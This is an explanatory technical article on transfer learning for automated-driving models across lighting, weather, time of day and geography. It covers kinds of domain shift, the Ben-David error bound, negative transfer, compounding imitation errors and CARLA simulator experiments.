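# Transfer learning for driving models across lighting, time of day, geography and weather: what to transfer, when and how

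## The question and the terms it needs

Transfer learning is the branch of machine learning that reuses what a model learned in one setting to make it work better in another. A driving model is a computer program, now usually a neural network, that turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a path for the car. It learns from recordings, each made on a particular road, at a particular time and in particular weather. Automated driving needs transfer learning because developers also want to run the model in conditions that the recordings leave out.

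In *Is it Safe to Drive?*, a review of what makes road scenes hard for automated cars, Guo, Kurup and Shah (2018) asked whether a model trained in good midday light would drive as well at other hours, in other places and in all weather. They left the question open, writing that the field still had to understand what to transfer, when and how in the case of driving. The public driving data they catalogued partly explains why the question was hard to answer at the time. About a third of the 45 datasets had no variety in weather, season, night driving or lighting, and only two varied in all four. Cityscapes, already a popular set of labelled street images, covered 50 cities in Germany, Switzerland and France, but mostly in daytime and in good to middling weather.

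### What, when and how to transfer

The three questions go back to Pan and Yang's 2010 paper *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, which gave the field much of its vocabulary. Pan and Yang first define a domain as a pair, {X, P(X)}. X is the feature space, which contains every input the model could receive, and P(X) is a probability distribution that describes how often each input occurs. For a car with a single front camera, X is every image the camera could produce. Boston by day and Boston at night share that X, but dark images are common at night and rare by day, so P(X) differs and the domains differ.

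A task is also a pair, {Y, P(Y|X)}, where Y is the set of possible answers and P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the input X. In object labeling, Y is a list such as car, cyclist and pedestrian. A driving policy is the part of a system, or the whole model, that turns sensor readings into a planned path. For a policy, Y is the set of possible paths, and P(Y|X) describes which path a good driver would choose in a given scene.

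Transfer learning then involves a source domain and task, where the model learned, and a target domain and task, where it must now work. The domains, the tasks or both differ. Any attempt to use knowledge from the source to improve predictions in the target counts as transfer learning. Zhuang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning*, extend the definition to several sources, which suits a developer with data from a dozen cities. Driving researchers use "domain" a little more loosely than Pan and Yang do, to mean a set of conditions together with the sensor data they produce, and the word has that sense below.

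"What to transfer" asks which part of the source knowledge holds in the target. A pedestrian at the kerb may step out at midnight as well as at noon, so that piece of knowledge should carry over. Knowledge of how cars look may not. Many night-time vehicle detectors rely on lit lamps, as Guo and colleagues note, and a model that learned at midday has had little reason to pick up that cue. Pan and Yang sort the things a developer can carry across into four groups. Applied to a move from Boston to Singapore, these are

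- individual training examples, such as the Boston frames that most resemble Singapore streets;
- a representation, meaning an internal description of the scene that serves in both cities;
- the model's parameters, so that training in Singapore starts from the Boston network and not from random numbers;
- relations within the data, such as the way cars slow down behind one that brakes.

"When to transfer" asks whether transfer is worth attempting. Transfer can leave a model worse in the target domain than it would be without it, which Pan and Yang call negative transfer. Zhuang and colleagues give an example from language learning, where the similarity between Spanish and French can lead a Spanish speaker to use the wrong words or verb endings in French. A similar problem could arise when a driving model moves from Boston to Singapore. Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore,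 so left turns cross oncoming traffic in Boston and right turns do in Singapore. The streets look similar enough that a Boston model could plan confidently but wrongly in Singapore. Pan and Yang observed in 2010 that most researchers worked on "what" and "how" and assumed that source and target were related. The theory of error bounds, covered next, makes the question of when to transfer more precise.

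The choice of method, or "how to transfer", depends largely on what data the developer has from the target. With no data from Singapore, the developer can only use the Boston model there as it is, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. With unlabelled video from Singapore, the developer can try domain adaptation, for example by having the model label the frames it is most confident about and then training it on those labels. With labelled Singapore drives, the developer can train the model further in the ordinary way.

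### Covariate, label and concept shift

Domain shift is any difference between the source and target distributions, and some kinds are much harder to correct than others. Names for these kinds varied so much that Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) set out to standardise them in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Their definitions use P(x), how often an input occurs, and P(y|x), how likely each answer is to be correct for that input.

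In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. When a street darkens in the evening, for example, the images change but the correct path along the street does not. The standard remedy is to weight the source data by the ratio of target to source probability. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) derives this method step by step. If dusk makes up 5% of the source frames and 20% of the target frames, each dusk frame in the source gets a weight of 4. If the source has no night frames, reweighting cannot supply them.

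Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in how often each answer occurs, while the inputs for each answer look the same as before. Pedestrians look much the same in a suburb and in a city centre, but the centre has far more of them, so a detector trained in the suburb will underestimate how often they appear. Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie this kind of shift to problems in which the answer produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. This is the case in object detection, where the pedestrian produces the pixels, but in planning the scene leads to the action. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also use the term for the appearance of a class that was absent from the training data, such as an unfamiliar kind of vehicle.

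Concept shift is a change in P(y|x) itself, so the same input now has a different correct output. For example, the correct lane in a photograph of an empty two-lane road depends on the country. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift the hardest of the three. Kouw and Loog explain that it is hard because learning how inputs and outputs relate in the target requires observing both together, so unlabelled target data is not enough. This is less of an obstacle for a planner, because the path a human driver took through a recorded scene can serve as the label, whereas an object detector needs someone to draw the boxes.

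The strict definitions let only one thing change at a time, but moving between real conditions usually changes more than one. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered it impossible to solve the case where P(x) and P(y|x) both change. Kouw and Loog are a little less pessimistic and say that learning will often be impossible unless the two domains are related in some way that a method can exploit. Driving domains usually are related, since roads, cars and people have a lot in common everywhere, and this is the main reason to hope that transfer will work.

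### Sorting light, hour, weather and place

A change in lighting is mostly a covariate shift. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test on the premise that such a change should not alter a driver's plan. They took street frames with a pedestrian near the car's path and gave six publicly released driving policies three versions of each: the original, one with the pedestrian erased, and one darkened and tinted to look like night. A separate detector still found the pedestrian in about 90% of the darkened frames, so the information was still there. Even so, darkening the frames moved every policy's plan further than erasing the pedestrian did. On the main set of frames, erasing the pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening did. The darkening was a filter that added no headlights, glare or reflections, so it tests sensitivity to brightness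 more than it tests night driving. But the results do show that a change to the image that doesn't affect the correct plan can still change a model's plan considerably.

Real darkness also removes information. If a camera records nothing beyond the reach of the headlights, a method has nothing to recover there, and Guo and colleagues note that detecting pedestrians at night often takes additional thermal or infrared data. Apart from lighting, time of day also causes label shift, because the numbers of cars, cyclists and pedestrians differ between rush hour and three in the morning.

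Weather can change both what a car's camera sees and how its tyres grip the road. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) groups lighting and weather together as causes of covariate shift in driving, which is right for the camera, because rain, fog and snow blur and hide things. Hodge and colleagues, reviewing work on agents that learn by trial and error, separate changes in what an agent senses, such as a switch from day to night, from changes in how the world responds to its actions, such as a change in tyre friction.

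A stopping distance makes the difference concrete. A car of mass m at speed v carries kinetic energy ½mv². On a flat road the brakes can oppose the motion with a friction force of at most μmg, where g is 9.81 m/s² and the coefficient μ measures the grip between tyre and road. Stopping over a distance d uses up the energy when ½mv² = μmgd, so

d = v² / (2μg),

and the mass drops out. At 50 km/h, which is 13.9 m/s, a dry road with μ = 0.7 gives a stopping distance of about 14 m. A snowy one with μ = 0.2 gives about 49 m. (Both values of μ are round figures for illustration, and the formula leaves out the time it takes to react.) A car that starts braking 14 m before a crossing stops in time on the dry road. On the snow it reaches the crossing at about 42 km/h.

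The same physics shows what the planner has to do differently on snow. To stop within a distance d, a car travelling at speed v must brake at v²/(2d). Yang and colleagues use this quantity, with a margin of two metres, to grade how dangerous a scene is. Without the margin, a car doing 50 km/h with a pedestrian 30 m ahead must brake at 3.2 m/s². The dry road allows up to 6.9 m/s², so the stop is routine, but the snowy road allows only 2.0 m/s², so the car cannot stop in time. To stop on snow, it would have to be doing 39 km/h or less. The grade depends on speed and distance but not grip, so it is the same on both roads.

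Whether this counts as concept shift depends on the model's input. Snow is visible, so a model with enough snowy examples could learn to drive more slowly on white roads, and for that model the move to winter is a covariate shift. Black ice looks much like a wet road, so a model with only a camera can receive the same picture in two situations that require different actions. It needs another input to distinguish them, such as the outside temperature or wheel slip. This also affects how models should be tested. Guo and colleagues describe two studies that generated images of the same place in different weather and counted a large change in the model's manoeuvre as an error. Both reported thousands of errors in top-ranked models. It is reasonable to expect similar steering round a bend in different weather, but wrong to expect similar speed and braking in snow, which was one of only two conditions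 the generated images covered.

A change of geography involves all three kinds of shift. Road layouts and buildings look different, which is covariate shift. The mix of traffic changes, and some signs and vehicles are new, which is label shift. Traffic rules also differ, so the same scene can require a different action, which is concept shift. Hodge and colleagues list an American car imported to the United Kingdom under covariate shift, because vehicles, weather and road layout differ from what its designers expected. The change in driving side, however, is concept shift. As with ice, context can reduce this shift. A model may be able to infer which country it is in from oncoming cars, signs or a satellite position, provided that its training data included both countries that drive on the left and countries that drive on the right.

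The size of a shift in driving conditions only partly indicates how much performance will suffer. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compares sets of driving scenarios by testing whether a classifier can tell which of two sets a scenario came from. Between weeks, the classifier was right 53.4% of the time, little better than chance, while scenarios from different regions differed more clearly. The paper cautions that a detectable shift need not change every performance measure by as much. Losses also differ between kinds of shift. In closed-loop tests in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), performance fell by about 31% from day to night but only about 7% from dry roads to rain.

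### The option of not transferring

A developer deciding when to transfer a model can also choose not to transfer it to some conditions. An automated system's operational design domain is the set of places, weather, light and road types in which its makers intend it to operate, and Hodge and colleagues stress that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside it. A robotaxi company that keeps its cars off the road in snow, for example, does not need to adapt its driving model to snow.

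A model can fail inside its declared domain, because the conditions it handles well are not the same as the conditions the domain covers. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its design domain. A rare European sign is inside, but the detector may fail on it because the training images included too few examples. It may also miss a sign that had plenty of training images, because of how its makers set up the training. More data from the target helps with the rare sign but may do nothing for the well-represented one. Guo and colleagues point out that at the edge of its domain, a partly automated car can hand control back to its driver, whereas a fully automated one has to slow down or stop by itself.

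### Systems, tests and scores

Driving systems come in two broad designs. A modular system has separate components that detect objects, track them, find the lanes and locate the car on a map, and a planner that uses their output to choose a path. An end-to-end model is a single network that goes from sensor data to a planned path. The design affects transfer. If darkness makes the detector in a modular system less accurate, its developers can adapt only the detector and check its output to see whether the repair worked. In an end-to-end model, darkness may affect any part of the network, and the clearest sign of it is a change in the plan. The six policies that Yang and colleagues tested were end-to-end, and three of them were vision-language-action models, which build the driving policy on a network that handles both images and text.

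Tests also come in two forms. In an open-loop test, the model proposes a plan for a recorded moment, and the tester compares the plan with what happened or checks it for collisions. The next moment comes from the recording whatever the model proposed. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the car carries out each action, which affects what the model sees next. If a model drifts slightly to the right at night, the error stays small in an open-loop test because each frame puts the car back where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, the drift accumulates until the model corrects it or leaves the lane. Open-loop tests have the advantages of using real images and needing few resources.

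Open-loop scores can also miss serious errors. A common one of these scores is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's. Yang and colleagues computed it on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives from Boston and Singapore, with and without the pedestrian. The two scores differed by at most 0.07 m, so a policy that ignored pedestrians would have scored about as well as one that took them into account.

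Four other scores recur in the evidence:

| Score | How it works |
|---|---|
| mIoU (mean intersection over union) | For labelling every pixel of an image. For each class, divide the pixels that prediction and truth share by the pixels that either one covers, then average over the classes. |
| PDMS | For a four-second plan in NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives. Runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. |
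| Route completion | For closed-loop tests. The percentage of a set route that the car covers before the test ends. |
| Driving score | Route completion times a penalty factor that shrinks with each collision, red light or other infraction. |

mIoU falls quickly when a prediction is misaligned. If a model marks 100 pixels as pedestrian, the true pedestrian covers 100, and half of them coincide, the score for that class is 50 out of 150, or one third. PDMS, the NAVSIM score, multiplies a weighted average of softer qualities, such as progress, by pass-or-fail gates, so one failed gate can reduce an otherwise good plan's score to zero. An average over many scenes may therefore mostly reflect one gate. When Yang and colleagues applied an extended version of PDMS to 783 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore, the map-compliance gates accounted for 95% of the spread between policies. The policy that came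 first on all the scenes came fifth of six on the 246 scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path.

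## What theory says about when transfer can work

Measuring a model's performance in a target domain with a score such as mIoU or PDMS requires annotated data from that domain. Learning theorists study how much a developer can know about that performance before collecting those annotations, using labelled drives from the source domain and only unlabelled video from the target.

### The Ben-David bound

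The best-known answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a frame contains a pedestrian, and define a model's error in a domain as the share of frames it gets wrong. For every model in a given class, such as all networks of one design, they proved that, leaving aside a correction for limited data,

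target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

Here d measures how far apart the images of the two domains are, and λ (lambda) is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the class can achieve.

The distance d is formally called the HΔH-distance, where H is the class of models. Any two models in H disagree on some share of the source images and some share of the target images, and d is twice the largest gap between those two shares for any pair of models in H. A difference between domains therefore adds nothing to d if no model in H can respond to it.

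To prove the bound, let h be the model in use and h* the model that attains λ. On target images, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement. By the definition of d, that rate changes by at most ½d between target and source images. On source images, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. The source and target errors of h* add up to λ, so the target error of h is at most its source error plus ½d plus λ.

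A developer can estimate the distance without labels by training a second classifier to tell the domains apart. The estimate of ½d is 1 minus the sum of two error rates, the share of source images classified as target and the share of target images classified as source. A classifier that guesses at random gets half of each wrong, so ½d is 0. A classifier that makes no errors gives ½d = 1, which makes the bound useless because no error rate exceeds 1. In the week-to-week comparison of driving scenarios described earlier, the classifier was right 53.4% of the time, which would give about 0.07 if both weeks supplied equally many scenarios. These estimates tend to be too low because the best classifier is hard to find and because the bound strictly needs one that can mark out every region where two models disagree.

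λ cannot be estimated in a similar way, because measuring it takes labelled target data. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of that data would not need to adapt a source model.

### Fog, and a change of driving side

A made-up example shows that d can be large even when λ is small. Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong on 5% of clear frames, and a classifier can tell foggy frames from clear ones with a 2% error rate on each. Then ½d is 0.96. Suppose one network, trained on labelled frames of both kinds, would be wrong on 2% of clear frames and 4% of foggy ones, so λ is at most 0.06. The bound on the detector's error in fog is then 0.05 + 0.96 + 0.06 = 1.07, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

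But nearly all of that bound comes from the distance term, which a developer can reduce through alignment, meaning training the network so that its internal features look alike in both domains. If a classifier working from the aligned features assigns 45% of the frames from each domain to the wrong one, ½d drops to 0.10 and the bound to 0.21, provided that alignment has not raised λ. In very thick fog, λ would be large too, because the image would contain no information about a pedestrian for any model to use.

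Suppose a model must choose between the left and right lanes in two countries that drive on opposite sides. Suppose also that a tenth of the frames in each country, such as pictures of empty two-lane roads, look the same in both, occur equally often, and require opposite lanes. The model gives one answer per image, so it is wrong on each of these frames in one country or the other. Its two error rates add up to at least 0.1, so λ is at least 0.1. Neither a larger network nor alignment can get below that, because the model still gives one answer per image.

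If a tenth of frames look the same in both countries but need different answers, a model that is perfect in the source country gets that tenth wrong in the target. If the remaining frames have the same appearance and correct answers in both countries, the distance between the source and target frames is zero and the bound is exactly 0.1, the true error. Context such as a satellite position still helps because it identifies the country. Labelled target drives also help, because λ is the lowest combined error a single model can achieve across both countries, and a company that has moved permanently can give up the old country's answers.

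### Weighting the source data, and the missing night

Importance weighting, the standard remedy for covariate shift, multiplies the loss on each source frame x by p_T(x)/p_S(x), the ratio of the frame's target probability to its source probability. The average weighted loss over the source then equals the average loss over the target, because p_S(x) times the ratio is p_T(x). *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) builds on this identity to estimate a model's target error from only source labels and target inputs.

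A domain classifier can estimate the ratio, as *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) explains. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of frames from each domain and gives a frame probability D of coming from the target, the ratio for that frame is D/(1 − D). The dusk frames that got a weight of 4 in the earlier example would have D = 0.8.

Reweighting can be unreliable even when the source contains some night driving. Suppose night makes up 30% of target driving but only 10 of 10,000 source frames. Each of those ten frames gets a weight of 300, and the estimate for night driving depends entirely on them. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a frame's weight, the 10,000 weighted frames are equivalent to about 110 unweighted ones.

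If the source has no night frames, p_S(x) is zero for every night image and the ratio would require dividing by zero. The source frames still get finite weights, so the calculation runs, but its result describes only the daytime part of the target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues more generally that adaptation is impossible when the domains do not overlap, unless the developer adds another assumption.

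*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the gap affects concept shift as well as the weights. Where the source has no images, it has no labelling rule to compare with the target's, so the amount of concept shift there is undefined, and any value fits the data equally well. Day drives alone cannot establish whether the right action is the same at night. Chen and Xia instead find the way to move one set of images onto the other with the smallest total change, then compare the labels within each resulting pair. This mostly pairs similar images, so a night frame might be paired with a dusk frame. Their error bound assumes that the model's output changes smoothly with the image. Measuring concept shift this way still requires labels from both domains.

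Weighting can also do harm that the developer cannot see. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that reweighting the source to bring it closer to the target can raise λ by any amount. Suppose the ambiguous empty roads make up 2% of source frames and 10% of target frames. A model that gives the target's answer on those roads is wrong on only 2% of source frames, so λ can be as low as 0.02. Weighting the source to match the target raises those roads to 10% of the source and λ to 0.1.

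### How alignment can raise the error

The condition that λ must not rise during alignment matters a great deal. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where perfect alignment leads to failure on an easy problem. Every input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is 1 above −½ and 0 below. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is 1 below 1½ and 0 above. The rule "answer 1 between −½ and 1½" is right everywhere, so λ is 0.

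Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the domains. Both sets then fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so no classifier can tell which domain an input came from. But the correct label is now 1 in the upper half of the range for the source and in the lower half for the target. At every point a model is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two errors always add up to 1. A model with no source error is therefore wrong on every target input. Alignment has reduced the distance to 0 but raised λ from 0 to 1, and a developer without target labels can observe only the change in distance.

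Aligning day and night features could remove information that a pedestrian detector needs. By day, a pedestrian in dark clothes is often a dark shape on a lighter road, but in headlights the same person can be a bright shape on a dark road. A model can work out which case applies if its features preserve absolute brightness. An alignment step that rescales both domains to the same range removes that cue, so the model keeps treating "darker than the road" as a sign of a pedestrian in scenes where the reverse is true. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives another example, in which alignment does worse than random guessing, although a model trained only on the source works on the target.

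Alignment also fails under label shift. Suppose 5% of suburban frames and 40% of city-centre frames contain a pedestrian. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both places, a detector that uses them must report pedestrians equally often in both. If it reports a pedestrian in 5% of frames, the correct rate for the suburb, it misses pedestrians in at least 35% of city frames. At any reporting rate, its error rates in the two places add up to at least 35%. Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound on this sum using a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Their bound is only 7% for these numbers, and they acknowledge that it may not be the tightest possible.

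They also tested for the effect on three collections of digit images whose digits occur in different proportions. They trained the network to align its features across collections by making it hard for a domain classifier to tell which collection an image came from. Target accuracy rose steeply for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving, so a developer with no target labels would have had no obvious sign of when to stop training.

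### Negative transfer and the value of target labels

Whether transfer has done harm depends on what it is compared with. Wang and colleagues propose training the same algorithm twice, once on source and target data together and once on target data alone. They subtract the second run's target error from the first run's and call the difference the negative transfer gap. Transfer is negative when the gap is above zero. Both runs must use the same algorithm, because otherwise the algorithm, rather than the source data, might cause the difference.

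Suppose a detector trained on Boston frames plus 500 labelled Singapore frames errs on 20% of frames in Singapore, and one trained on the 500 alone errs on 30%. The gap is −10 points, so the Boston data helped. With 50,000 labelled Singapore frames, the errors might be 13% with the Boston data and 12% without it, so the same data now hurts. With no labelled Singapore frames, a detector trained without the Boston data would do little better than guess, so Wang and colleagues consider negative transfer unlikely in that case, but beating a guess is nowhere near enough for driving.

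They argue that negative transfer arises because images and answers occur together differently in the two domains and the algorithm fails to discard the part that differs. They therefore train the domain classifier on pairs of image and answer, and weight each source example by D/(1 − D). An empty Boston road paired with "keep right" would get a weight near zero, because that pair does not occur in Singapore. Across four image benchmarks, this weighting improved all six of the transfer methods they added it to and largely avoided negative transfer, but it works best with some labelled target data from which to learn the pairs. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reviews about fifty remedies.

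Ben-David and colleagues calculated that source data stops improving their bound once there are more than C/A² labelled target examples. C is the VC dimension of the model class, a measure of its complexity, and A is the total gap between the domains, made up of ½d, λ and an allowance for limited unlabelled data. With C = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 examples. Above it, using source data makes the bound worse, however much source data is available. Halving A quadruples the threshold, so data from a closer source remains useful with more labelled target examples.

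They chose those values to resemble an experiment on Amazon product reviews, in which a classifier separated favourable from unfavourable clothing reviews with help from reviews of other products. Error rose with the distance between clothing and the other product, as measured by a domain classifier. The balance of source and target data that minimised the bound also gave low error in practice. A driving network is far more complex than a linear classifier over 1,600 words and phrases, so the figure of 3,130 does not apply to it, though the general relationship probably does.

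### Mistakes that build up along a drive

The results so far treat frames as independent draws from a fixed distribution, but a car that acts on its own plans partly determines which frames come next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes this effect for models that learn by copying an expert, as most driving policies do from human drivers. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the model departs from the expert's action with average probability ε per step, measured on the expert's own drives. Over T steps, the model's expected total cost is then at most the expert's plus T²ε.

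With ε = 0.001 and T = 200 steps (20 seconds at ten decisions a second), T²ε is 40 bad steps. Errors that did not affect later steps would add only Tε, or 0.2. Because ε is an average over steps, all the errors can fall at the start, which is the worst case. A policy that goes wrong at the first step in 20% of drives, and otherwise copies the expert perfectly, has an average error rate of 0.2/200 = 0.001. If a wrong first step spoils the rest of the drive, the expected number of bad steps is 0.2 × 200 = 40. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the number of bad steps grows this way.

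Errors spread evenly over the drive do less damage, but still a lot. *Imitation Learning*, lecture notes by Vodrahalli (2017), describes a game in which a learner sees a 0 or a 1 and must press one of two buttons. The right button depends on the digit and the last button pressed. After one slip, the expert's rule gives the wrong button in every round until a second slip cancels the first. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote for problems of this kind gives about 18 expected mistakes for the same ε and T. If darkness tripled ε to 0.003, the formula would give about 42.

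Mistakes on the road are usually easier to recover from than mistakes in the button game. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most uTε if a single mistake adds no more than u to the cost of the rest of the drive when the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 5, that is at most one bad step in 200. A slight drift in an empty lane has a small u because a good driver would correct it within a few steps, while braking too late on snow has a large one. Here ε must be the error rate in the situations the model itself gets into, which recordings of a human driver do not show. Their algorithm, DAgger, collects those situations by letting the policy drive. It records what the expert would have done at each point and trains the next policy on all the data gathered so far.

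Moving a policy from day to night therefore adds two kinds of error. Darkness raises ε on recorded night drives, and when the policy controls the car, the resulting mistakes make the car drift into situations that no recording contains. The Ben-David bound, applied to recorded night drives, covers the rise in ε but not the drift, and an open-loop test doesn't measure the drift either.

### Estimating target performance without labels

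These bounds are worst-case ceilings and don't predict failure rates, so a model with a ceiling of 1.07 may still work well. The Ben-David bound's correction for limited data can also be very large, about 0.86 at 95% confidence for a class of complexity 1,601 and a million unlabelled images from each domain. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data to get meaningful numbers. The bounds also average over all frames, so a detector that errs on 1% of them could satisfy a strict bound and still miss the pedestrians who step into the road.

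Kouw and Loog explained that unlabelled target video cannot reveal a concept shift, and *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that this is true however much video there is. More video improves the estimate of how often each image occurs but gives no information about which answers are right. An assumption that links the domains, such as covariate shift, can supply that information, but the unlabelled data cannot confirm the assumption.

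*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) examines transfer for methods that return a set of possible answers guaranteed to contain the right one, say, 90% of the time. Without target labels or an assumption linking source and target, the method has to allow for a target in which every answer is equally likely whatever the image. For 40 types of traffic sign, the sets would then need to contain 36 types on average, too many to be useful to a planner.

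Practical estimators of target accuracy rely on an unverified assumption that must hold at least roughly. The simplest, average confidence, uses the model's average confidence on target images as its estimated accuracy. A more cautious method, Dis², trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the original on source images and to disagree with it as much as possible on target images. If the critic still disagrees with the original on few target images, the original is probably accurate in the target. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, refined this by ignoring disagreement on target images that a domain classifier mistakes for source images, where the original model should be reliable. They compared the methods on several image collections, including satellite photographs and everyday objects, and one collection of online comments, but no driving datasets.

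| Method | Average miss, ordinary training | Safe predictions, ordinary training | Average miss, aligned features | Safe predictions, aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% | 10.9 points | 3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.6 points | 29% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| Dis² | 15.3 points | 99% | 8.8 points | 75% |
| ODD | 11.9 points | 93% | 7.4 points | 73% |

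The average miss is the mean distance between predicted and true accuracy, and a prediction is safe if it does not exceed the true accuracy. Thresholded confidence, the share of images on which the model's confidence exceeds a set cut-off, comes close on average but usually overstates accuracy. For a car, a prediction that is 12 points too low is probably better than one that is 7 points too high. The critic-based methods become less dependable on aligned features. Mishra and Liu explain that alignment can discard information that matters in the target and still make the domains appear to overlap, which is the problem Zhao and colleagues described.

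Both critic-based methods also assume that λ is 0. For the two countries with opposite lanes, if all the images matched, a critic that agreed with the model in the source could not disagree with it in the target. Either method would then predict an accuracy near 100%, when the true accuracy would be 90%.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes a similar effort with radar. An estimator that relied on the detector's own predicted labels generally got worse as those predictions drifted. One that used the mix of labels in the training data as its reference held steady, and most of its estimates fell within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. That is accurate enough to catch a detector that a new environment has disabled, but not to tell a 1% error rate from a 3% one.

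Stavropoulos improves the bound by training for shift multiaccuracy instead of low source error. Shift multiaccuracy requires that, for every simple rule f in a chosen class, the model disagrees with f on target images no more often than f is wrong on source images, plus a small margin. Checking this takes no target labels. If f is the rule that attains λ, the model's target error is at most its disagreement with f on target images plus f's target error. That disagreement is at most f's source error plus the margin, so the model's target error is at most λ plus the margin. The model's source error therefore drops out of the Ben-David kind of bound. In the fog example, if the distance term stayed at 0.10, the bound would fall from 0.21 to 0.16.

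Stavropoulos's framework also lets the learner refuse to transfer when it cannot certify a small margin, as a company might keep its cars out of a new city. The learner must accept only when source and target images have the same distribution, so it may refuse a harmless shift. It would also have to accept a move between two countries whose roads looked identical but whose traffic drove on opposite sides, because that difference affects only λ.

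## Simulator experiments that change one condition at a time

Learning theory's bounds don't predict how much worse a policy will drive in a new domain, so researchers have to measure it. This is difficult with recorded drives, because a night recording usually differs from a day recording in streets, traffic and driver as well as light. In a simulator, a researcher can send the same car down the same route twice and change only the weather. If the policy does worse after the change across enough routes, the weather is the cause.

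*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator of that name, which became the standard one for this research. The simulator uses a video-game engine to draw a town from 3D models of roads, buildings, cars and people. The researcher picks the weather and light from a list and sets the number of cars and pedestrians. Fixing the random seed makes the cars and pedestrians behave the same way on every run.

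Changing the town in CARLA is a less precise experiment than changing the weather. The road layout, buildings, surface textures and routes all change together, so the test cannot show which of them lowered performance.

### New weather and new towns in CARLA

The first experiments, by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, compared three systems: a modular pipeline, a network that learned to imitate about 14 hours of human driving, and a system that learned by trial and error from a reward signal over about 12 days of simulated driving. They trained all three in Town 1 in four weathers: clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain and wet streets after rain. They then tested them in an unseen Town 2, and in two weathers missing from training, a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset. A run succeeded if the car reached its goal within the time the best route would take at 10 km/h. Collisions did not end a run.

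On the hardest task, navigating among moving cars and pedestrians, the imitation network succeeded on 83% of runs in its training conditions, 82% in new weather and 38% in the new town. The modular pipeline succeeded on 77%, 89% and 24%, respectively. The trial-and-error network succeeded on only 7% in its training conditions, so it had little to transfer. Routes in the new town were about half as long, so the drop there can't be due to longer routes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attributed the difference between new weather and the new town to the training data, which covered four weathers but only one town. The new weathers were also mild and close to combinations of rain and sunset, which the systems had already encountered separately.

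Success rate is a poor measure of how safely a car drives. In the new town, the imitation network hit another car about every 0.6 km, compared with every 3.3 km in the old one. In new weather, its success rate barely changed, but it hit other cars more often, every 1.9 km, and pedestrians less often.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, built a stricter test called NoCrash, in which any collision above a set force ends the run as a failure. It has three levels of traffic. Their main policy, CILRS, learned by copying a computer-controlled expert for 10 hours in Town 1. Its image network started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. CILRS succeeded on these shares of runs:

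| Traffic | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 47% | 23% | 24% |

Performance again dropped a little in new weather and a lot in the new town. It dropped even more in heavy traffic, but mostly because the task is harder, since the training data already included plenty of cars and pedestrians.

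In the first row, for empty streets, CILRS unexpectedly did far better when both the town and the weather were new than when only the town was. The new weathers were missing from training but may have been easier to see in. The training weathers included heavy rain at noon, whereas the new ones were soft rain and drying streets at sunset. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their modular pipeline, saying that its perception happened to work better in the test weathers.

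How much a policy seems to lose also depends on the definition of success. Codevilla and colleagues ran CILRS on the 2017 benchmark too, where collisions are allowed. On its hardest task CILRS went from 92% in training conditions to 90% in the new town and weather, a loss of 2 points. In regular traffic on NoCrash it went from 83% to 56%, a loss of 27 points. (The 2017 figures are also for the best of five training runs, and the NoCrash ones are averages.)

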